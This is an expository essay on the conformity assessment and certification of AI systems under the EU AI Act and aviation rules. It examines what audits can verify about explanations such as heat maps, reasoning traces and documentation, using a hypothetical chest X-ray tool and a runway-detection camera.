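# Conformity assessment and certification of AI systems: what audits can and cannot verify about explanations

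## Conformity assessment, certification and four kinds of explanation

Conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. The CE mark on a toy and the certificate on the wall of a lift are familiar signs of it. The practice developed around manufactured goods, and lawmakers are now applying it to artificial intelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by the risks they pose, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. Regulators also increasingly want such systems to be explainable. The two demands are hard to combine because an assessor can only confirm what can be checked, and people use the word "explanation" for at least four different things.

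A hypothetical hospital uses a tool that reads chest X-rays. For each image, the tool returns a pneumonia score between 0 and 1, a heat map that colours the regions that are supposed to have driven the score, and a short written rationale, such as "there is a cloudy area low in the right lung". A doctor sees all three before deciding what to do for the patient.

### Who assesses what

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets the international vocabulary and leaves the technical requirements to other documents. It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", whether in detail or in general terms. If the requirement is that the tool shall display an explanation with every score, a heat map of any quality fulfils it. The assessor has to check whether the heat map is true to the model only if that is also a stated requirement.

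The standard also distinguishes assessments by who carries them out. When the company that makes the X-ray tool checks its own product, the assessment is first-party, even if a consultant does the work on the company's behalf and under its control. A hospital that tries out the tool before buying it makes a second-party assessment, since it has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. EU law uses "internal control" for a conformity assessment that the provider carries out without an outside body, and "notified body" for an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. "Assessor" means whoever does the checking, whether that is the provider, a notified body, an authority or a technical service, which tests vehicles for approval authorities.

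Five activities tend to run together in ordinary speech. Applied to the X-ray tool they look like this:

| Activity | Who acts | On what object | Against which requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory, or the provider's own engineers | The tool, run on X-rays with known diagnoses | A stated characteristic, such as the share of pneumonias found, measured by a set procedure |
| Inspection | An inspector | The tool as installed on the ward | Detailed rules, or general ones that call for professional judgement, such as "warnings must be easy to notice" |
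| Audit | An internal or external auditor | Often the provider's management system: its files, records and staff | Requirements fixed before the audit starts |
| Certification | A certification body independent of the provider | The tool, or the provider's management system | The requirements that the certificate names |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The laboratory, inspection body or certification body | Competence, impartiality and consistent operation |

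Testing, inspection and audit produce evidence. Certification is the written attestation that follows, in which a third party states that the object meets the specified requirements. If the provider makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation applies to the checkers. An accredited laboratory has shown that it can test competently, but accreditation alone provides no information about the X-ray tool. The body that issues a certificate may repeat its checks at intervals, which the standard calls surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the certificate. The certificate by itself does not give the hospital a legal guarantee.

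"Audit" has a looser sense in writing about AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts as an audit ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for US courts. The journalists found racial bias, but no certificate was at stake. The paper also reports that outsiders put little trust in audits by a company's own staff, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

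### Tests of the product, records of the process

Assessors get evidence about the product by running or examining it, and evidence about the process from files, interviews and the provider's quality management system. A quality management system is the set of procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests, releases and corrects its products. European product law allows both kinds of evidence. An EU decision of 2008 sets out a range of assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies, describes each one. In module A the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. In module F a notified body examines the products, either every one or a random sample. In module H the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system instead, and in the variant H1 it also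 examines the product's design. The AI Act's own procedures resemble A and H1.

Product evidence and process evidence support different conclusions. Suppose a laboratory runs version 3.1 of the X-ray tool on 2,000 images of adults from four hospitals, and the tool finds 92% of the pneumonias. We can infer that version 3.1 will do about as well on similar patients and scanners. We cannot infer anything about its performance on children, or anything with certainty about version 3.2. Suppose instead that an auditor finds the company's quality system in good order. We can infer that the company has a working process for detecting and correcting any drop in performance in version 3.2, but we cannot infer how accurate any version is.

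The organisations behind the best-known quality standard, ISO 9001, have been quite blunt on this point. In IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, the standard's publisher and the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, explained that ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system and sets none for its products. A certificate therefore does not imply that anyone has certified the product. (They later replaced this communiqué with a joint document on management systems in general, as the IAF noted in *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019).)

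Process evidence matters for software because no one can test every possible input. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2^100 different forms, or about 10^30, and a chest X-ray has far more pixels, each with many shades of grey. Testing a well-chosen sample of the images that hospitals really produce gives a decent estimate of average accuracy, but much less information about the rare image on which the tool fails badly. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under the older European directives on medical devices expected software makers to undergo a full quality assurance procedure because software could not be tested exhaustively. The current regulations no longer make this procedure compulsory, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no software manufacturer that had chosen a route without it.

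Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, go further, arguing that AI systems need both kinds of evidence. They argue that a one-off examination of the product is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to predict from the outside, and that an audit of the organisation alone leaves the system itself unexamined. Whether a company follows its own procedures also becomes clear only over time, so the checks have to continue. All of them work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vouches for auditors and laboratories, and readers may want to allow for that. Their argument still seems largely sound, though it is stronger for some systems than for others. A tool that learns in use can become different from the version the laboratory tested. If the provider freezes the X-ray model, the model does not change, and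 any change comes from the hospital, such as a new scanner or a younger set of patients.

In Europe, the process side has so far moved faster. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which concerns the provider's quality management system. The others were still in development in October 2026, according to that month's update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

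The gap between the two kinds of evidence is wide for explanations. An auditor could find that the maker of the X-ray tool has a written procedure for checking its heat maps, that the right people signed it, and that staff carry it out before every release. Even then, the procedure might not distinguish good heat maps from bad ones. To find out, someone would have to examine the procedure itself and test the heat maps.

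### Four things called an explanation

The kind of explanation most familiar to an assessor is the technical documentation, in which the provider records how it designed, built and tested the system and what the system's limits are. For the X-ray tool, it might show that the developers trained the model only on adults and that the model misses more pneumonias in images from portable machines. This explains the system in general, but not why Mrs Smith's X-ray scored 0.83 this morning.

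The heat map is meant to explain the 0.83. It is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method produces it after the model has given its output. More exactly, it is a feature attribution. The method gives each input feature (here each pixel or patch of the image) a number that estimates its contribution to the score, and the software then turns the numbers into colours.

A reasoning trace is the text in which a language model writes out steps before or alongside its answer. Whether the X-ray tool's written rationale counts as one depends on how the provider built it. If a single model reads the image and writes out steps towards the score, the rationale is a reasoning trace. If one model computes the score and a separate language model then puts the heat map into words, the rationale is a second post-hoc explanation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal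 Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies the second design, using a language model to describe the results of a separate attribution method. In that design, the attribution may misrepresent the prediction, and the description may misrepresent the attribution. The doctor sees the same fluent sentence with either design, and that sentence may be medically sound without describing how the tool computed the score. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes this point about reasoning traces in general, which can lay out a valid path to an answer even if the model reached that answer another way.

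The last kind of explanation consists of the reasons an institution gives to the person affected. Mrs Smith asks why the hospital started her on antibiotics. A proper answer might mention the score, but it would also mention her fever, what the doctor heard through the stethoscope, and the hospital's policy of treating at once when the score exceeds 0.8. No heat map could account for that policy, because people at the hospital chose the threshold. The hospital's reasons can be good or bad regardless of how good the heat map is.

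These differences are part of why Verma and colleagues distinguish explainability from auditability. Explainability concerns whether people can understand a system's workings and decisions. Auditability concerns whether the system and the processes around it can be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards, which depends on records, logs and access. A model that nobody can explain may still have good records, although they add that explanations help an audit.

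### Plausible, faithful, stable, useful

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A radiologist can judge it by looking at the screen, without access to the model. For example, a heat map might highlight the cloudy patch in a lung, where a radiologist would look. If an engineer then replaces the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random ones and the heat map still highlights the same patch, the explanation is as plausible as before but cannot be faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues for the general rule that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same when the weights are randomized.

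Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and might capture different aspects of faithfulness. A faithful heat map can also be quite implausible. Suppose most of the pneumonia cases in the training data came from one hospital, whose staff place a metal letter in the corner of each image, and the model learned to look for the letter. A faithful heat map would highlight that corner, and an assessor would most want to see this heat map because it shows that the model relies on the letter.

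Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input or the model changes slightly. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes tests for both kinds of change, which treat stable importance scores as a sign of faithfulness. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a heat map that coloured the middle of both lungs on every X-ray would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model. A faithful heat map can also be unstable. If the model reacts erratically to a trivial change in the image, the heat map should change erratically too.

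Usefulness is the degree to which an explanation helps its user do their task better. For the X-ray tool, one would compare doctors who see the heat map with doctors who see only the score, and count how many wrong scores each group catches. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ties the value of explanations to prediction, since a faithful one should help an observer foresee how the model will behave on related inputs. That is a reasonable test, but a doctor also needs to judge whether to believe a score. A heat map could correctly show that the model relies on the lower right lung, yet look much the same whether the score is right or wrong. It would be faithful and might well be stable, but it would not help the doctor make that judgment.

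If lawmakers require only that a system be "explainable", they do not specify which of these objects the assessor should examine or which of these properties that object should have. What could an assessor check about the technical documentation, the heat map, the reasoning trace and the reasons the hospital gives Mrs Smith, and with what evidence?

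## What the EU AI Act requires of explanations and who checks it

The AI Act is relevant to all four of these objects, though none of its rules mentions heat maps or reasoning traces by name. Articles 11 to 15 bind the provider and concern the system as sold, so an assessor can check compliance beforehand. Article 86 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and applies only after that organisation has made a decision about someone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, making a small change to Article 11 but leaving Articles 12 to 15 and Article 86 unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the additions and deletions in its copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

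### What the provider must show before sale

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developers set the system to optimise, the data they used, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider must also assess what technical measures deployers need to interpret the output, so the maker of the X-ray tool would have to explain in writing how the heat map helps doctors read the score. An assessor could check that this passage exists and makes sense, but Annex IV does not require the provider to measure whether the heat map is true to the model. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and the 2026 amendment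 extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what it did. Article 13 comes closest to a duty to explain. The provider must design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the X-ray tool has a heat map, the instructions must describe it. If the tool returned only a score, the provider could argue that it had no such capability and that this requirement did not apply, though it would still have to meet the general transparency duty.

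Article 14 requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can correctly interpret its output, taking account of the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. A doctor who trusts an unfaithful heat map, and so believes that the score rests on the cloudy patch when it rests on the metal letter in the corner, has not interpreted the score correctly. A notified body could object on this ground, but the objection would depend on the single word "correctly", because the article sets no standard for the interpretation tools themselves.

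Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a figure, but it obliges the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. Once the maker of the X-ray tool has declared that it finds 92% of pneumonias, a laboratory can test the tool against that figure. Providers have no matching duty to declare how faithful their explanations are. The Act's articles and annexes set no minimum for fidelity and specify no test method, not even the simple check with random weights.

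EU product laws usually state requirements in general terms and leave the figures to harmonised standards, because experts can revise standards more easily than parliaments can revise a statute. A fidelity threshold that suited heat maps on chest X-rays would probably make no sense for a tool that ranks job applications. Until the standards exist, however, an assessor who doubts a heat map has the authority to object but no agreed measure to cite.

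### What binds after sale

Conformity assessment covers the tool's design, not its use on the ward. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but no assessor checks before sale whether they read heat maps well. After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs in use, and national market surveillance authorities, which police products already on the market, can intervene.

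Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer has based a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These explanations are the deployer's own account of its reasons, so the provider cannot write them in advance, and no conformity assessment covers them.

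The right under Article 86 applies only to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A job applicant whom a company rejects with the help of a recruitment tool therefore has a claim. The X-ray tool is high-risk on a separate ground, as a medical device, so Mrs Smith has no claim unless the hospital also uses the tool for something on the list, such as deciding which emergency patients to see first.

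The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that follow, but it did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A rejected applicant who invoked it today would be relying on a right against high-risk systems before the rules that make a system high-risk apply. The right seems unlikely to have much practical force before December 2027.

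### The court case on explaining automated decisions

People have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. Someone subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The facts of that case closely resemble a textbook example of an unfaithful explanation.

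An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The calculation the agency described was apparently not the one that had led to the refusal.

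A court in Vienna had to decide how to enforce her right and appointed an expert to say what she would need. The expert listed the data about her that went into each factor, the formula, the value the agency assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also hand over a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true. The list is in effect an audit test, because if the stated formula does not reproduce the other scores, it is not the formula the agency used.

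The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the actual result differed from the one the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

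The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, and they are clearer on this than anything in Articles 11 to 15. The ruling is weaker on verification. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to determine that it is accurate, and the Court of Justice neither adopted the expert's list nor set another test. But its suggestion about changed data does produce explanations that can be checked. If the agency tells CK that it would have accepted her at a different address, anyone with access to the scoring system can change the address and see the result. This approach is harder to use for the X-ray tool, since it is not obvious what a slightly different version of Mrs Smith's lung would be.

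The GDPR right also depends on how much of the decision is automated. Mrs Smith's doctor sees the score and then decides, which usually puts the case outside the rule on solely automated decisions. But in 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can count as the decision if the organisation that receives it relies heavily on it. A hospital that treats patients at once whenever the score exceeds 0.8 may be closer to meeting that condition than its doctors think.

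### Two tools go through Article 43

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment, and the answer turns mainly on why the system counts as high-risk.

A tool that ranks job applications falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by format, but this tool remains high-risk because ranking applicants involves profiling them. For systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex, Article 43 prescribes internal control. The steps are in Annex VI, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces in *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024). The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies with the requirements for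 high-risk systems, including Articles 11 to 15. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity.

Nobody outside the company has to look at the tool's explanations before an employer uses them. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control also lacks the continuing surveillance that a notified body carries out, so the provider assesses its quality system once. Under Article 43(6), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the Commission can tighten this by requiring a notified body to assess systems covered by points 2 to 8. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

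The X-ray tool is assessed differently. Section A of Annex I lists EU product laws built largely on a common template, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system under one of these laws is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the law also requires a third-party assessment. The X-ray tool is itself a medical device, and because doctors use its output for diagnosis, it falls into a class that the Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body to assess. Its maker follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The notified body can require further evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and, as a last resort, obtain access to the model.

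The 2026 amendment also introduced codes that define which systems a notified body may assess. To assess the X-ray tool, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images. If a language model writes the rationale, the body would presumably also need the code for generative AI. The codes are based on the type of technology, and none of them concerns skill in testing explanations.

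| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | Annex III, point 4 | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| System that identifies people by their faces at a distance | Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
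| X-ray tool | Annex I, Section A | A notified body, under the medical device procedure | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a car or an aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Vehicle or aviation authorities, under their own rules | Whenever lawmakers write the requirements into those rules |

For now, providers of biometric systems mostly do not have the choice shown in the table. They can choose internal control only if the requirements for high-risk systems are covered by standards or by common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are missing. The standards are not ready. Notified bodies are also only beginning to become available. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes the testing company as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, for biometric systems.

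An outsider examines the X-ray tool before sale, but the AI Act gives Mrs Smith no right to an explanation. The job applicant has that right, even though the Act doesn't require an outsider to examine the recruitment tool.

### The case for relying on older product laws, and the gaps

Makers of medical software were dealing with notified bodies long before the AI Act. Under a separate AI procedure, two bodies would have read much the same file, charged for it twice and perhaps disagreed. Jacobs and colleagues, citing the Commission's 2020 white paper, report that it wanted to avoid such duplicate checks from the start. The procedures can be merged because the laws follow a common template, with shared definitions and a shared set of assessment modules. It also helps if assessors know the product. A body that has certified diagnostic software for years should understand the harm a missed pneumonia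 can do, which a machine learning specialist might not.

The drawback is that legislators chose the modules in the older laws with physical products in mind. Jacobs and colleagues tabulated the procedures open to each product category under the Section A laws and found that every module from A to H was available for at least one category. However, they found module H1, the closest to the AI Act's own notified-body procedure, only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many other products can go through modules B, C, F or G, which do not require an audit of the quality system. For example, when a toy maker has not applied harmonised standards, a notified body examines the toy's design (module B) and the manufacturer then checks its own production (module C). This is sensible for a plastic car, but if the toy contained a learning component on which a child's safety depended, nobody would have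 audited how the company handled changes in the component's behaviour.

Older product laws also determine which products are high-risk. If a product law does not require a third-party assessment, an AI system in that product is not classed as high-risk, even when it serves as a safety component, so the duties in Articles 11 to 15 do not apply. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, which need no notified body, whatever harm they could do, unless they are among the riskiest implants. Software made to prescription for one patient could therefore inform a life-or-death diagnosis without any duty under the AI Act to make its output interpretable. They call this a legislative design failure that needs urgent correction. Their reasoning is sound, but few companies build diagnostic AI for a single patient, so the gap is probably small for now. The broader worry that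 adding AI can make a previously harmless product risky without changing its class seems more important.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that the AI Act is ambiguous about products whose manufacturers can skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, as some product laws allow. Read strictly, the Act would not treat these products as high-risk, because third-party assessment is not compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading because Article 43 sets conditions for high-risk products whose manufacturers skip the notified body in this way, and those conditions would otherwise be pointless.

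### What lawmakers changed in July 2026

Jacobs and colleagues could assess only the Commission's proposal for the amendment. The proposal would have added an audit of the quality system for all Section A products, which they welcomed, but would also have deleted the provisions under which a notified body examines the technical documentation and tests the system. They warned that this would reverse the existing weakness, because a manufacturer using module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, could have obtained approval without anyone outside the company examining the AI system.

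The regulation that Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, in force since 27 July, improves on the proposal. It adds assessment and surveillance of the quality system, and keeps the examination of documentation and the tests. This closes the gap in the modules for Section A products that go to a notified body. The European Union also largely settled the ambiguity about harmonised standards in the way Jacobs and colleagues had proposed. The manufacturer of a high-risk product can still avoid the notified body where its product law allows, but only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

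The new text does not bring custom-made medical devices into the high-risk class. If anything, it narrows that class, because an AI function that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Lawmakers treated the three product sectors differently:

- Medical devices stay in Section A, so the X-ray tool keeps the route described above. By 2 August 2027, however, the Commission must specify where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection, and there it may limit individual duties in the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14 are among the duties it may limit, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall.
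- Machinery moves from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act.
- Aviation was already in Section B. The amendment adds a clause to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law, under which the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. That is a weaker obligation than applying them directly.

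The amendment also delayed the main duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Lawmakers cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Notified bodies under the older product laws may assess AI systems under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This deadline is six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so the arrangement will mainly help manufacturers who want an early assessment.

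A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A maker that launched the X-ray tool in spring 2028 could sell it for years without an assessment under Article 13, although medical device law would still apply. How often this happens will depend on whether authorities regard retraining the model as a significant change. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

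The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. By October 2026, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had become applicable (on 14 October), according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers and notified bodies still have only the general wording of Articles 13 and 14 on transparency and human oversight, the areas where a standard might specify how to test an explanation such as a heat map.

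## Aviation: evidence about how a system was developed

The AI Act leaves AI in aircraft to the aviation authorities, who were approving software long before any AI law existed. They examine how a program's maker specified, wrote and tested it, rather than estimating how often it will fail, because they expect a disciplined process to leave few mistakes. This works as long as a person wrote the program. The numbers inside a neural network come from training, so the authorities have had to work out what evidence could replace the usual records.

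### How authorities approve ordinary software

The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misbehaved, and the most severe outcome sets the software's assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage that the tests must reach |
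|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition changes the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Suppose a small program must warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. The company writes this first as a software requirement, then as a more detailed requirement that names the signals and units, and then as code. It keeps a trace in both directions, so an assessor can go from the requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or from any piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

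Structural coverage checks the tests. The company derives its tests from the requirements and then records which parts of the code they ran. At level C, one test with the aircraft at 400 feet and the gear up is enough, because it runs the line that sounds the warning. At level B, the company also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. At level A, it needs three tests: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (silence) and low with the gear down (silence). Comparing them shows that height and gear position each change the outcome on their own. If some code never runs in any test, either the company has missed a test or a requirement, or the code should not be there. Coverage therefore gives the assessor some reason to believe that the program does nothing beyond its requirements.

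This evidence shows that the code matches its requirements. The requirements can still be wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software behaved roughly as specified.

### Where the trace breaks

If the gear warning is replaced with a camera system that looks for the runway, the top requirement is still easy to write: in daylight and within 3 km, the system must mark the four corners of the runway to within five pixels. But a more detailed requirement would have to state which patterns of pixels make up a runway corner, on asphalt and on concrete, wet and dry, from every angle. Nobody can write that down, which is why the company is using a neural network. The company collects images, has people mark the corners by hand, and uses these examples in place of the missing requirement.

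Training begins with random weights. The software compares the network's prediction with the marked corners, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. The final value of any one weight depends on the whole set of images and on the random start. Training again from a different start produces different weights but about the same performance. The company therefore cannot tell an assessor which requirement a particular weight serves.

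The assessor can trace the code that runs the network, but what the network does depends on its weights. The code is a few loops that multiply numbers, add them up and replace negative results with zero, and it traces to a requirement for exactly that arithmetic. With different weights, the same loops could perform an unrelated task, such as recognising cats.

Structural coverage fails for the same reason. Processing a single photograph runs every loop in the code. It also produces both negative and positive values, so the code's only decision, which depends on the sign, goes both ways. Coverage can therefore reach 100% after one image, even though the assessor knows almost nothing about what the network will do with the next one.

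Neural networks are also repaired differently. If the gear warning has a bug, a programmer corrects the line and repeats the affected tests. If the camera system misses runways in snow, the company retrains the network on more images of snow, which can change all the weights and might make the system worse in summer.

### Learning assurance for a runway camera

The camera is modelled on a real visual landing system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, studied the system with the Swiss company Daedalean and published joint reports in 2020 and 2021. The system uses a camera to find the runway and guide the pilot towards it, and it flags when it is uncertain. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a human who takes every decision, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems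 have full authority.

EASA built on this work in Issue 02 of its non-binding *Concept Paper* (March 2024), which describes what companies can expect if they seek approval for machine learning. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to show that the company has found and corrected the errors in its learning process. The resulting model should meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

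Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements on the left arm, code at the bottom and tests on the right arm. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, the company collects data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second, it turns the trained model into software for the aircraft's hardware and verifies that software.

Before collecting any images, the company has to define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work and for which the company will gather evidence. For the runway camera, these might include distance, approach angle, time of day and visibility. EASA also expects sensor parameters, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The domain can be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. The maker of the X-ray tool could define its domain too, for instance by stating that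 the tool is for adults and for four named types of scanner.

The data then need their own requirements. The company must be able to show where each image came from, how people labelled it, how accurate the labels are and what protected the files from corruption. EASA expects an unambiguous trace from the finished data sets back to their sources, and each operation along the way must be reproducible. The assessor can again follow a trace, but it now leads from the model to its data rather than from code to requirements.

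The company divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. EASA warns that if the model does badly on the test set and the company then changes the model, it may have to collect a new test set, because it has used the old one to make design choices.

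It is harder to show that the data cover the whole domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter into ranges, which splits the domain into boxes, and count the images in each box. With ten parameters of five ranges each, there are 5^10 boxes, or nearly ten million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes completeness in such spaces as a significant engineering hurdle. For performance measurement, EASA expects the tests to cover every pair of parameters, which is far more manageable. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of ranges, for a total of 1,125 combinations, and one image covers 45 of them. But a company could pass this check without testing a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach together. No list of parameters can capture every feature of an image either, and EASA concedes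 that no one can codify every possible background.

### How much the tests can promise

A model usually does better on the images it learned from than on new ones. EASA asks for a quantified limit on this gap, called a generalisation bound. In symbols, if E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the error to expect in operation, the company must show that

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap it will tolerate and δ is the chance that the promise fails.

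One way to get such a bound is to use the complexity of the model. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that a family of models could label in every possible way. With n training examples, the gap stays below

√[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

with probability 1 − δ. Take a network with a VC dimension of one million and give it ten million images. At δ = 1%, the formula guarantees only that the gap is below 55 percentage points, which is useless. To bring it down to one point, the company would need about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that for large networks these bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

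The alternative is to take the bound from a separate test set, so that the model's complexity no longer matters. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent test images are enough to bring the measured error rate within ε of the true one, with at most a δ chance of being wrong. For a margin of one percentage point and a 1% chance of being wrong, this comes to about 26,500 images. A company could collect that many, but they have to be independent, and a video of one approach yields thousands of nearly identical frames. A margin of one percentage point is also very coarse compared with the one-in-a-billion limits on catastrophic failures in aviation.

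Averages also can't show the bad cases, so EASA asks for evidence of stability and robustness as well. The company checks stability by adding small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain. It checks robustness with fog, snow, images from outside the domain, and adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

Since no set of tests can cover every possible image, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points to formal verification, in which software proves that a network has some property for all inputs in a given region. Reluplex, the first such solver designed for deep networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. A proof is stronger evidence than any test. But each ACAS Xu network takes only a handful of inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other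 aircraft, so an engineer can write down what it should do, for example give no alarm if the other aircraft is far away and slow. A rule for the camera network would have to begin "if the image contains a runway", and nobody could specify that condition. At present, a proof about a camera network is more likely to show that small changes to one particular image will not alter the answer. EASA calls formal methods promising but limited to such local evaluations.

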